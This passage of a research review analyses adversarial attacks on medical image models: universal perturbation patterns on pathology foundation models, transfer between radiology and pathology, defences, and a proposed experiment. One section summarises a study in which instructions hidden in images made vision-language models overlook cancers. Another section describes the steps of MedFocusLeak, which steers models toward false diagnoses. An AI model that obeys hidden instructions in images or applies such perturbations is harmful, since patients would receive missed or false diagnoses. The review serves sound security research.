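The attack worked less well on smooth muscle. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the tissue's dense, uniform texture, which they think fine noise cannot fully disrupt. This explanation is not entirely convincing, because they describe fat, which is mostly empty background, as more vulnerable than muscle. The attack may instead have moved the features of all tiles close to those of smooth muscle, so that muscle tiles kept their correct label by accident. Their plots do show the attacked features in a tight cluster. Counting how many attacked tiles of other tissues the classifiers labelled as muscle would test this.

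### Is the pattern imperceptible?

The abstract describes the changes as visually imperceptible, but the main pattern's ε of 20 grey levels is 2.6 times the largest budget used by Bortsova and colleagues. They found the noise noticeable on tiles at budgets within the range they tested. Wang and colleagues call the attacked colorectal tiles almost indistinguishable from the originals, but write that the same pattern caused "clear visual perturbations" on the TCGA tiles. They did not ask pathologists to look for the pattern.

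A pathologist might also notice the pattern repeating. At 0.5 μm per pixel, it would recur every 112 μm across an attacked slide and could look like a faint grid at low magnification. Reducing ε makes the pattern harder to see but consistently weakens the attack. The results therefore show that a fixed pattern can transfer widely, but not that it would go unnoticed.

An attacker who altered a stored slide would also have to line up the pattern with the tiles that the hospital's software cuts. In the reported experiments, the researchers added the pattern to tiles that were already cut. If the software began cutting 50 pixels further along, each tile would contain pieces of two or more copies of the pattern.

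### Does this overturn the case for vision transformers?

In 2022, Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues presented ViTs as a more robust choice than CNNs for pathology. The universal pattern shows that a ViT's design alone does not make it safe, even from an attacker who has never seen its weights. This does not refute the 2022 result, which concerned much smaller white-box perturbations.

The results also don't show that CNNs are safer. On the TCGA tiles, KimiaNet lost 30 points and CSCO lost 39, within the range for the ViTs, even though the researchers had computed the pattern on a ViT. A fair comparison would also require computing patterns on CNNs and testing both designs at several perturbation limits, including limits below one grey level.

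A hospital's choice of model design may matter less than whether it builds on a public foundation model, which an attacker can also download.

### Whole slides and attempted defences

Wang and colleagues also tested SlideChat, a model that answers questions about whole slides. They computed a new pattern on CONCH, the model that SlideChat uses to read tiles, and added it to the tiles before feature extraction. Accuracy fell from 79.3% to 60.6% for oestrogen receptor status, but only from 54.2% to 49.1% over all slide-level questions. They conclude that the damage accumulates when the model combines the tiles. However, the overall loss was only 5 points, compared with 48 to 85 points in the colorectal results above. This fits better with much of the damage being diluted, though SlideChat also had less accuracy to lose.

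Blurring each tile restored most of the accuracy, because it removes fine detail from the pattern. But it also removes detail from the tissue, a loss of quality the researchers consider clinically unacceptable. When they included the blur in the optimisation, the new pattern defeated the defence on the source model and lowered accuracy on the others.

A defence called robustness tokens adds learned inputs to a ViT to keep its features stable. It raised UNI2-h's accuracy under attack only from 12.3% to 14.4%, and it lowered Prov-GigaPath's from 48.7% to 10.0%, even though the defended Prov-GigaPath performed normally on unaltered tiles. Wang and colleagues suggest adversarial training with their patterns instead, but they do not report testing it.

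### Foundation models in radiology

Nobody appears to have published an equivalent experiment in radiology, testing one fixed pattern on several foundation models. Pal and colleagues describe adversarial research on chest X-rays as comparatively limited, although they cite earlier work on universal perturbations for X-ray classifiers. *A Survey on Trustworthiness in Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* (2024) mentions PGD attacks on PLIP, a pathology image-text model. Its example for MedCLIP, another medical image-text model, is a backdoor attack, which tampers with the model before use instead of altering a patient's image.

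Models that answer questions about medical images are vulnerable to adversarial attacks. In *SafeMed-R1* (2025), PGD attacks lowered the overall accuracy of ordinarily fine-tuned models to about 25% across several imaging types, while adversarial training preserved much more of it. These results come from attacks on the tested models' input images and do not measure transfer from a surrogate model.

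Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues (2026), in *When Background Matters*, come closest to a radiology counterpart. They attacked 1,000 medical images, including X-rays, CT, MRI and mammograms but no pathology slides. Their surrogates were four versions of CLIP, a public model trained to match images with text. The attack works as follows:

1. A language model writes a plausible but false diagnosis, and the software prints it on a blank white image.
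2. A segmentation model outlines the area that matters for the real diagnosis, and the software picks ten large squares from the background.
3. Over 300 steps, the software changes those squares so that the surrogates' features for parts of the medical image become more like their features for the printed diagnosis.
4. An extra term in the loss draws attention away from the diagnostic area and towards the altered background.

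The next table shows scores for three target models at different budgets. A language model judged each answer, rewarding subtle changes to the diagnosis and penalising irrelevant ones. Higher scores mean a more successful attack.

| ε | Share of full range | Qwen2.5-VL | Gemini 2.5 Pro | MedVLM-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 1.6% | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 8/255 | 3.1% | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| 16/255 | 6.3% | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.39 |

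General-purpose surrogates were therefore enough to affect both general models and MedVLM-R1, a medical model. The scores don't measure the share of diagnoses that the attack made wrong, and the main comparison gives no score for unaltered images, so some of the success at 4/255 may be mistakes the models would have made anyway. A noise control also matters, because Cui and colleagues found that ordinary image defects alone lowered a related model's performance on questions about medical images by 54% (Gemini 2.5 Flash).

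The changes Ghosh and colleagues make, of up to 16 grey levels, could be easy to see in a smooth background, since Bortsova and colleagues could see noise of 2.55 levels on X-rays. Ghosh and colleagues call their changes imperceptible because they leave the diagnostic area untouched, although they criticise earlier attacks for leaving conspicuous distortions on greyscale images.

*Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) also includes a case study of transfer to GPT-4.1, using 100 chest X-rays, 25 each of normal lungs, COVID-19, viral pneumonia and lung opacity. The attack caused some serious diagnostic errors, but each category has too few images to compare the risks for different diseases.

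Neither study shows whether radiology foundation models are easier or harder to attack than pathology ones. Ghosh and colleagues computed a new perturbation for each image and scored written answers, while Wang and colleagues used one fixed pattern and measured classification accuracy. A closer comparison would involve computing a fixed pattern on one chest X-ray foundation model, applying it at the same share of the pixel range to several others, and training a simple classifier on each model's features.

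## Transfer between radiology and pathology

"Transfer between radiology and pathology" can mean three things, each of which needs different evidence. The same attack method may work on both image types, one fixed pattern may fool both radiology and pathology models, or an attack on a model that handles both image types may cause errors on both.

| Claim | What the attacker reuses | Evidence that would support it |
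|---|---|---|
| The same method works on both | The algorithm, such as PGD | Separate attacks on an X-ray model and a pathology model that each do more damage than random noise |
| One pattern works on both | The pattern | A pattern computed from X-rays that fools a pathology model more often than a random pattern does, or the reverse |
| An attack on a shared model harms both | The model, or a surrogate for it | Attacks on one model that reads both types, with more damage on each than random noise causes |

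### The same method on both image types

FGSM and PGD need only a model's gradients, so they can run on any image model. Bortsova and colleagues found that both methods did far more damage than shuffled noise to both X-ray and pathology tile models. Mouton and colleagues found that AutoAttack cut the accuracy of ordinarily trained models of both types to about zero. These results establish the first claim for standard attacks on classifiers.

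Curl and colleagues tried more methods on both radiology and pathology images, but their models had never learned the medical tasks. White-box attacks on CNNs succeeded least often on chest X-rays, at 79.6%. The researchers suggest that X-rays are harder to attack because one image can show several of 14 findings, but that would not explain why the ViTs got every X-ray wrong.

Some attacks rely on a feature that only one image type has. For example, an attack that varies the amount of stain at each pixel has no equivalent on an X-ray.

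### One pattern for both

No published experiment appears to have computed a pattern on radiology images and tested it on pathology images, or the reverse.

Such an experiment would have to distinguish a pattern that transfers from one made for both image types. Foote and colleagues computed their universal pattern by adding up a model's losses over many tiles and searching for the pattern that made the sum largest. An attacker with access to an X-ray model f_R and a pathology model f_P could add up the losses of both:

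$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\ \sum_{i \in R} L\big(f_R(x_i+\delta),\,y_i\big) + \sum_{j \in P} L\big(f_P(x_j+\delta),\,y_j\big)$$

A joint pattern, added to both X-rays and pathology tiles, could fool both models even if they had nothing in common. Suppose both models are linear, all their weights have the same magnitude, and their signs agree at half the pixels by chance. At those pixels, one change pushes both models towards an error. At the rest, a change that pushes one model towards an error pushes the other away from it, so the attacker can favour each model at half of these pixels and the effects cancel. Each model still receives half the effect of a pattern made for it alone, and doubling ε, the maximum change per pixel, would make up the difference. A joint pattern could therefore be dangerous without being evidence of transfer.

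### Patterns computed from photographs

The nearest evidence comes from two studies by one research group. In *Universal adversarial attacks on deep neural networks for medical image classification*, Hirano, Minagi and Takemoto (2021) computed universal patterns from medical images and used them to attack seven CNN designs. The networks were pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on images of skin lesions, chest X-rays or optical coherence tomography (OCT), which uses light to image a cross-section of the retina.

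In *Natural Images Allow Universal Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification*, Minagi, Hirano and Takemoto (2022) then replaced the medical images with 100,000 everyday photographs. The attacker no longer needed any medical images but still needed the medical model's gradients.

The table shows the fooling rate (the percentage of predictions that changed) for the Inception-v3 design. Pattern sizes are percentages of the size of an average image. Size means Euclidean length for skin images and X-rays, and the largest pixel value for OCT images.

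| Model's starting weights | Images | Size of pattern | Pattern from medical images | Pattern from ImageNet photographs | Random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Skin lesions | 4% | 92.2 | about 80 | 14.1 |
| ImageNet | Chest X-rays | 4% | 81.7 | about 50 | 2.4 |
| ImageNet | Retinal OCT | 6% (8% for photographs) | 73.9 | about 60 | 3.4 |
| Random | Skin lesions | 8% | 92.7 | 50.0 | 7.3 |
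| Random | Chest X-rays | 8% | 45.9 | 22.2 | 0.4 |
| Random | Retinal OCT | 16% | 74.5 | 75.3 | 9.9 |

Patterns from photographs were usually weaker than patterns from medical images, but always much stronger than random ones. The choice of public photo collection mattered little on skin lesions and X-rays, but on OCT, patterns from Open Images reached about 40%, compared with 60% for those from ImageNet.

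The 50% figure for chest X-rays understates the harm. The X-ray model classified about 80% of the photographs as pneumonia, so the algorithm was most effective when it pushed images towards "normal". The resulting pattern made the model classify most X-rays as normal. Half the test X-rays were normal, so their predictions stayed the same, but the model missed most of the pneumonia cases.

Minagi and colleagues also computed targeted patterns. An ImageNet pattern targeting the normal class made Inception-v3 classify 97.6% of X-rays as normal, compared with 55.7% for a random pattern. One targeting pneumonia made it classify 60.0% as pneumonia, compared with 45.0% for a random pattern. Hiding disease was therefore much easier than inventing it, probably because of the same imbalance in how the model classified photographs.

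Both studies call their patterns almost imperceptible, but this is doubtful for X-rays. Based on the average image norm Hirano and colleagues report, a 4% pattern changes a typical X-ray pixel by about 5.4 grey levels, or 3.1 if they counted three colour channels. Bortsova and colleagues could see noise of only 2.55 levels on X-rays. The 8% limit for OCT allows changes of about 20 levels.

These results show that an attacker can use unrelated images to compute a pattern for a medical model. Minagi and colleagues computed a separate pattern for each medical model, so the results do not show that one pattern works on two image types. Neither study included pathology. The same method might use X-rays to compute a pattern for a pathology model, but an attacker would still need that model's weights.

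### Does ImageNet pretraining carry the pattern?

Minagi and colleagues argue that fine-tuning changes a pretrained network only a little, so the medical model still responds to photographs much as the original did. If so, an X-ray model and a pathology model that started from the same ImageNet network might share some of that network's weaknesses.

The linear argument gives a rough estimate of how much of an attack could transfer. Suppose fine-tuning leaves the sign of each weight unchanged with 80% probability, independently in the two models. The signs then agree at 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the pixels, where both models kept the original sign or both reversed it. A pattern computed on one model would have 0.68 − 0.32 = 36% of its effect on the other, because the pixels where the signs disagree cancel part of the effect. The attacker would need nearly three times the ε for the same effect.

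To test the role of pretraining, Minagi and colleagues trained the same design from random weights. One way to compare the results is to calculate how much of the effect a pattern keeps when it comes from another image type:

$$T = \frac{F_{\text{other}} - F_{\text{random}}}{F_{\text{same}} - F_{\text{random}}}$$

F_other is the fooling rate of a pattern from another image type, F_same that of a pattern from the target's own image type, and F_random that of a random pattern. A value of 0 means no transfer, and 1 means the source images make no difference.

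On skin lesions, T is about 0.84 for the pretrained model and 0.50 for the randomly initialized one. Patterns from medical images worked equally well on both models, so the drop is consistent with pretraining helping patterns from photographs. On X-rays, T falls only from about 0.60 to 0.48. The randomly initialized X-ray model was also harder to fool with patterns from X-rays, even at twice the size, so much of its resistance was not specific to patterns from photographs. On OCT, T is about 1 without pretraining, although a limit of 16% allows changes as large as 40 grey levels.

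Pretraining therefore seems to help, but patterns can transfer without it. Minagi and colleagues cite earlier work that found CNNs sensitive to particular wave patterns. If that sensitivity comes from their architecture, an X-ray CNN and a pathology CNN could share it even if they had different starting weights and training images.

Pretraining might also matter less for transfer in pathology than in radiology. In Bortsova and colleagues' main experiment, it helped attacks transfer between X-ray models but not between pathology tile models.

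### From a chest X-ray model to photographs

*Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations* (2019) describes a harder test, in which the attacker has neither the target model nor any of its training images. The attacker trains a generator, a network that takes an image and returns an altered version within the limit ε. During training, a fixed classifier scores each image before and after the change, and the generator learns to make the two sets of scores differ. The trained generator produces a different perturbation for each image.

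One experiment used CheXNet, a chest X-ray model, as the fixed classifier. The researchers trained one generator on X-rays and another on comics, then used both to attack ImageNet models on photographs. The table gives the fooling rates in per cent.

| ε in grey levels | Source of perturbation | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Gaussian noise | 23.6 | 18.1 | 17.1 |
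| 10 | Generator trained on X-rays | 40.8 | 22.0 | 20.5 |
| 10 | Generator trained on comics | 48.5 | 33.7 | 31.8 |
| 32 | Gaussian noise | 61.1 | 47.2 | 39.9 |
| 32 | Generator trained on X-rays | 88.1 | 62.2 | 59.5 |
| 32 | Generator trained on comics | 87.9 | 71.9 | 71.9 |

With perturbations limited to 10 grey levels, the generator trained on X-rays beat random noise by 17 percentage points on VGG-19 but by only about 4 on the other two models. The abstract's success rate of up to 99% at the same limit must come from other experiments.

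CheXNet is a DenseNet-121 that its developers initialized with ImageNet weights. The DenseNet-121 target had the same architecture and pretraining but the lowest fooling rates in the X-ray rows, so these similarities do not guarantee strong transfer.

The comics generator usually did better than the X-ray generator, although both learned from the same X-ray model. Comics resemble photographs more than X-rays do, at least in their colour and varied content. For an attack on tissue tiles, the source images might matter as much as the source model.

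### Differences that could break a shared pattern

A pattern has to match the size of the model's input. The pathology pattern of Wang and colleagues measures 224 × 224 pixels, while Hirano and colleagues used images of 299 × 299. Resizing a pattern blurs and weakens its finest details, so a pattern with broader features would survive better.

The problem is worse in stored files. Each value of the pattern alters one pixel on a stored tile, but it has to cover a block of about 11 × 13 pixels on a full-size hospital X-ray to survive shrinking. The attacker would therefore need to store two different patterns for both models to receive the same one.

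Clipping also changes the same pattern differently in the two image types. The area around the body on an X-ray is often pure black, so only the positive part of the pattern can appear there. Empty glass on a slide is close to pure white, so mainly the negative part can appear there.

Many models also divide pixel values by their standard deviation in the training images. If the standard deviation is 60 grey levels for X-rays and 40 for pathology tiles, a change of 4 levels becomes 0.07 on the X-ray and 0.10 on the tile. Stain normalisation would alter the adversarial pattern on the tile only, and converting a colour pattern to grey would cancel part of it.

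### Attacks on models that read many image types

General vision-language models, which answer questions about images, accept both X-rays and pathology images, so they are the obvious models for testing the third claim.

MedFocusLeak, the attack by Ghosh and colleagues, covers six image types, none of which is histopathology. The next table gives the language-model judge's scores, from 0 to 1, at an ε of 16/255.

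| Image type | InternVL | Qwen2.5-VL | BioMedLlama-Vision | MedVLM-R1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| CT | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.59 |
| MRI | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.67 |
| Mammography | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| Ultrasound | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.58 |
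| Skin (dermoscopy) | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.60 |

Apart from MRI, the average scores for the image types are very close, and the choice of target model made a much larger difference. The main exception is BioMedLlama-Vision, against which MedFocusLeak scored 0.93 on MRI and 0.29 on mammograms. Five rival attacks scored no more than 0.22 on mammograms against the same model, so the low score probably has more to do with the model than with MedFocusLeak. The paper labels the ultrasound scores for BioMedLlama-Vision, and apparently those for GPT-5, as "predicted", so they may not be measurements.

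Without a noise control, the scores may include ordinary variation in the models' answers. A rival method, FOA-Attack, scored below 0.1 on GPT-5 for every image type, so the judge did not give middling scores to everything. But FOA-Attack's results cannot replace a noise control, because the judge also gave low scores to answers that switched to another kind of scan.

The attack was also more noticeable than the paper's claim of imperceptible changes suggests. Three medical interns rated the quality of the attacked images 3.5 out of 5 on average, where 3 meant the changes were noticeable but the image was still interpretable, and 5 meant the image was indistinguishable from the original.

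Ghosh and colleagues expect MedFocusLeak to work less well on pathology slides, because it alters only the background and slides offer little of it. A tile full of tissue may have no background. A whole slide often has plenty of empty glass, but pathology software commonly discards those tiles before the model reads them. An attack that altered the tissue instead would not have this limitation.

Removing the largest of the four CLIP surrogates lowered the score from about 0.74 to 0.32 on Qwen2.5-VL and from 0.4–0.5 to 0.04 on Gemini. This suggests that the attack depended heavily on features shared with general image models. If a target uses the same features to analyze tissue, a version of the attack without the background restriction might also work on pathology images, but nobody appears to have tested this.

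Research on pathology vision-language models has mostly stayed within pathology. The survey *A New Era in Computational Pathology* (2024) lists a PGD attack on PLIP by Thota and colleagues. Wang and colleagues attacked SlideChat. Neither model is for both slides and radiology scans, so these attacks are not evidence for or against the third claim.

### Instructions hidden in images

One study tested the same attack on both radiology and pathology images, using the same models. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) hid written instructions in the input to make models overlook cancer. They tested four models from 2024: Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Reka Core.

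The models missed 17% to 41% of the cancers without an attack and 57% to 92% with hidden instructions. The success rate (the increase in the share of missed cancers) averaged 61% on histology, 58% on CT, 49% on MRI and 32% on both ultrasound and endoscopy. Only the difference between CT and ultrasound was statistically significant.

The study used only three images of each type, so the small gap between histology and CT is almost no evidence of which is more vulnerable. All the images showed cancer, so the study did not test false alarms. The models were worse at recognising the organ on histology and endoscopy images than on radiology images.

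Clusmann and colleagues support the third claim for attacks that use written instructions. These attacks work because the model follows text, whatever kind of image comes with it. An adversarial perturbation instead has to disturb the features the model extracts from an image, which may differ between an X-ray and a tissue tile. A classifier that does not follow text instructions would be immune to written-instruction attacks but still vulnerable to perturbations.

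### A direct test

A direct test would use chest X-rays and H&E tiles at the same resolution. It would include several tasks per image type, each with two equally common classes, the same number of training images and a similar AUC without an attack. Repeating the test with greyscale tiles would separate the effect of colour from that of tissue.

The researchers would then compare models that share an encoder, the part that turns an image into features, with models that do not. For each pair in the table, they would compute patterns on X-rays and test them on tiles, then do the reverse.

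| Models | Likely explanation if a pattern transfers |
|---|---|
| One shared encoder with a separate classifier for each image type | Both classifiers depend on the same features |
| Separate encoders of the same design, both started from ImageNet weights | Pretraining or design |
| Separate encoders of the same design, started from different random weights | Design, or weaknesses that both tasks produce |
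| Separate encoders of different designs, started from random weights | Weaknesses that both tasks produce |

The test would go as follows:

1. Compute each pattern from one image type only, and compute joint patterns separately.
2. Show single images to radiologists and pathologists who do not know which ones carry a pattern. For each image type, find the ε at which readers flag attacked images only slightly more often than clean ones.
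3. Scale each pattern to that ε and apply it to both image types. Repeat the test at one equal ε, because equal visibility may require a larger change on tiles than on X-rays.
4. Apply two random controls of the same strength. One shuffles the pattern's pixels. The other keeps the strength of each wave in the pattern but shifts the waves at random, because a pattern's coarseness alone may affect a model.
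5. Count only correct predictions that become wrong, separately for healthy and diseased images, and calculate T in both directions.

The researchers would need roughly 430 correctly classified images in each group to detect a difference between a 10% error rate under the attack and 5% under the control, with the usual 80% power and 5% significance level. They should also compute several patterns from different random starts, because testing one pattern, even on thousands of images, doesn't show how much the results vary between patterns.

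The researchers should also tune the attack for transfer. In *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models*, larger update steps kept increasing the damage to the source model, but the damage to other models peaked at an intermediate step size. If the researchers chose the pattern that most damaged the source model, they might wrongly conclude that patterns do not transfer.

To test the third claim, they would run PGD on the shared encoder separately for each X-ray and each tile, with the same visibility limits and noise controls. High error rates on both image types would show that the shared model is vulnerable on each, even if no single pattern worked on both.
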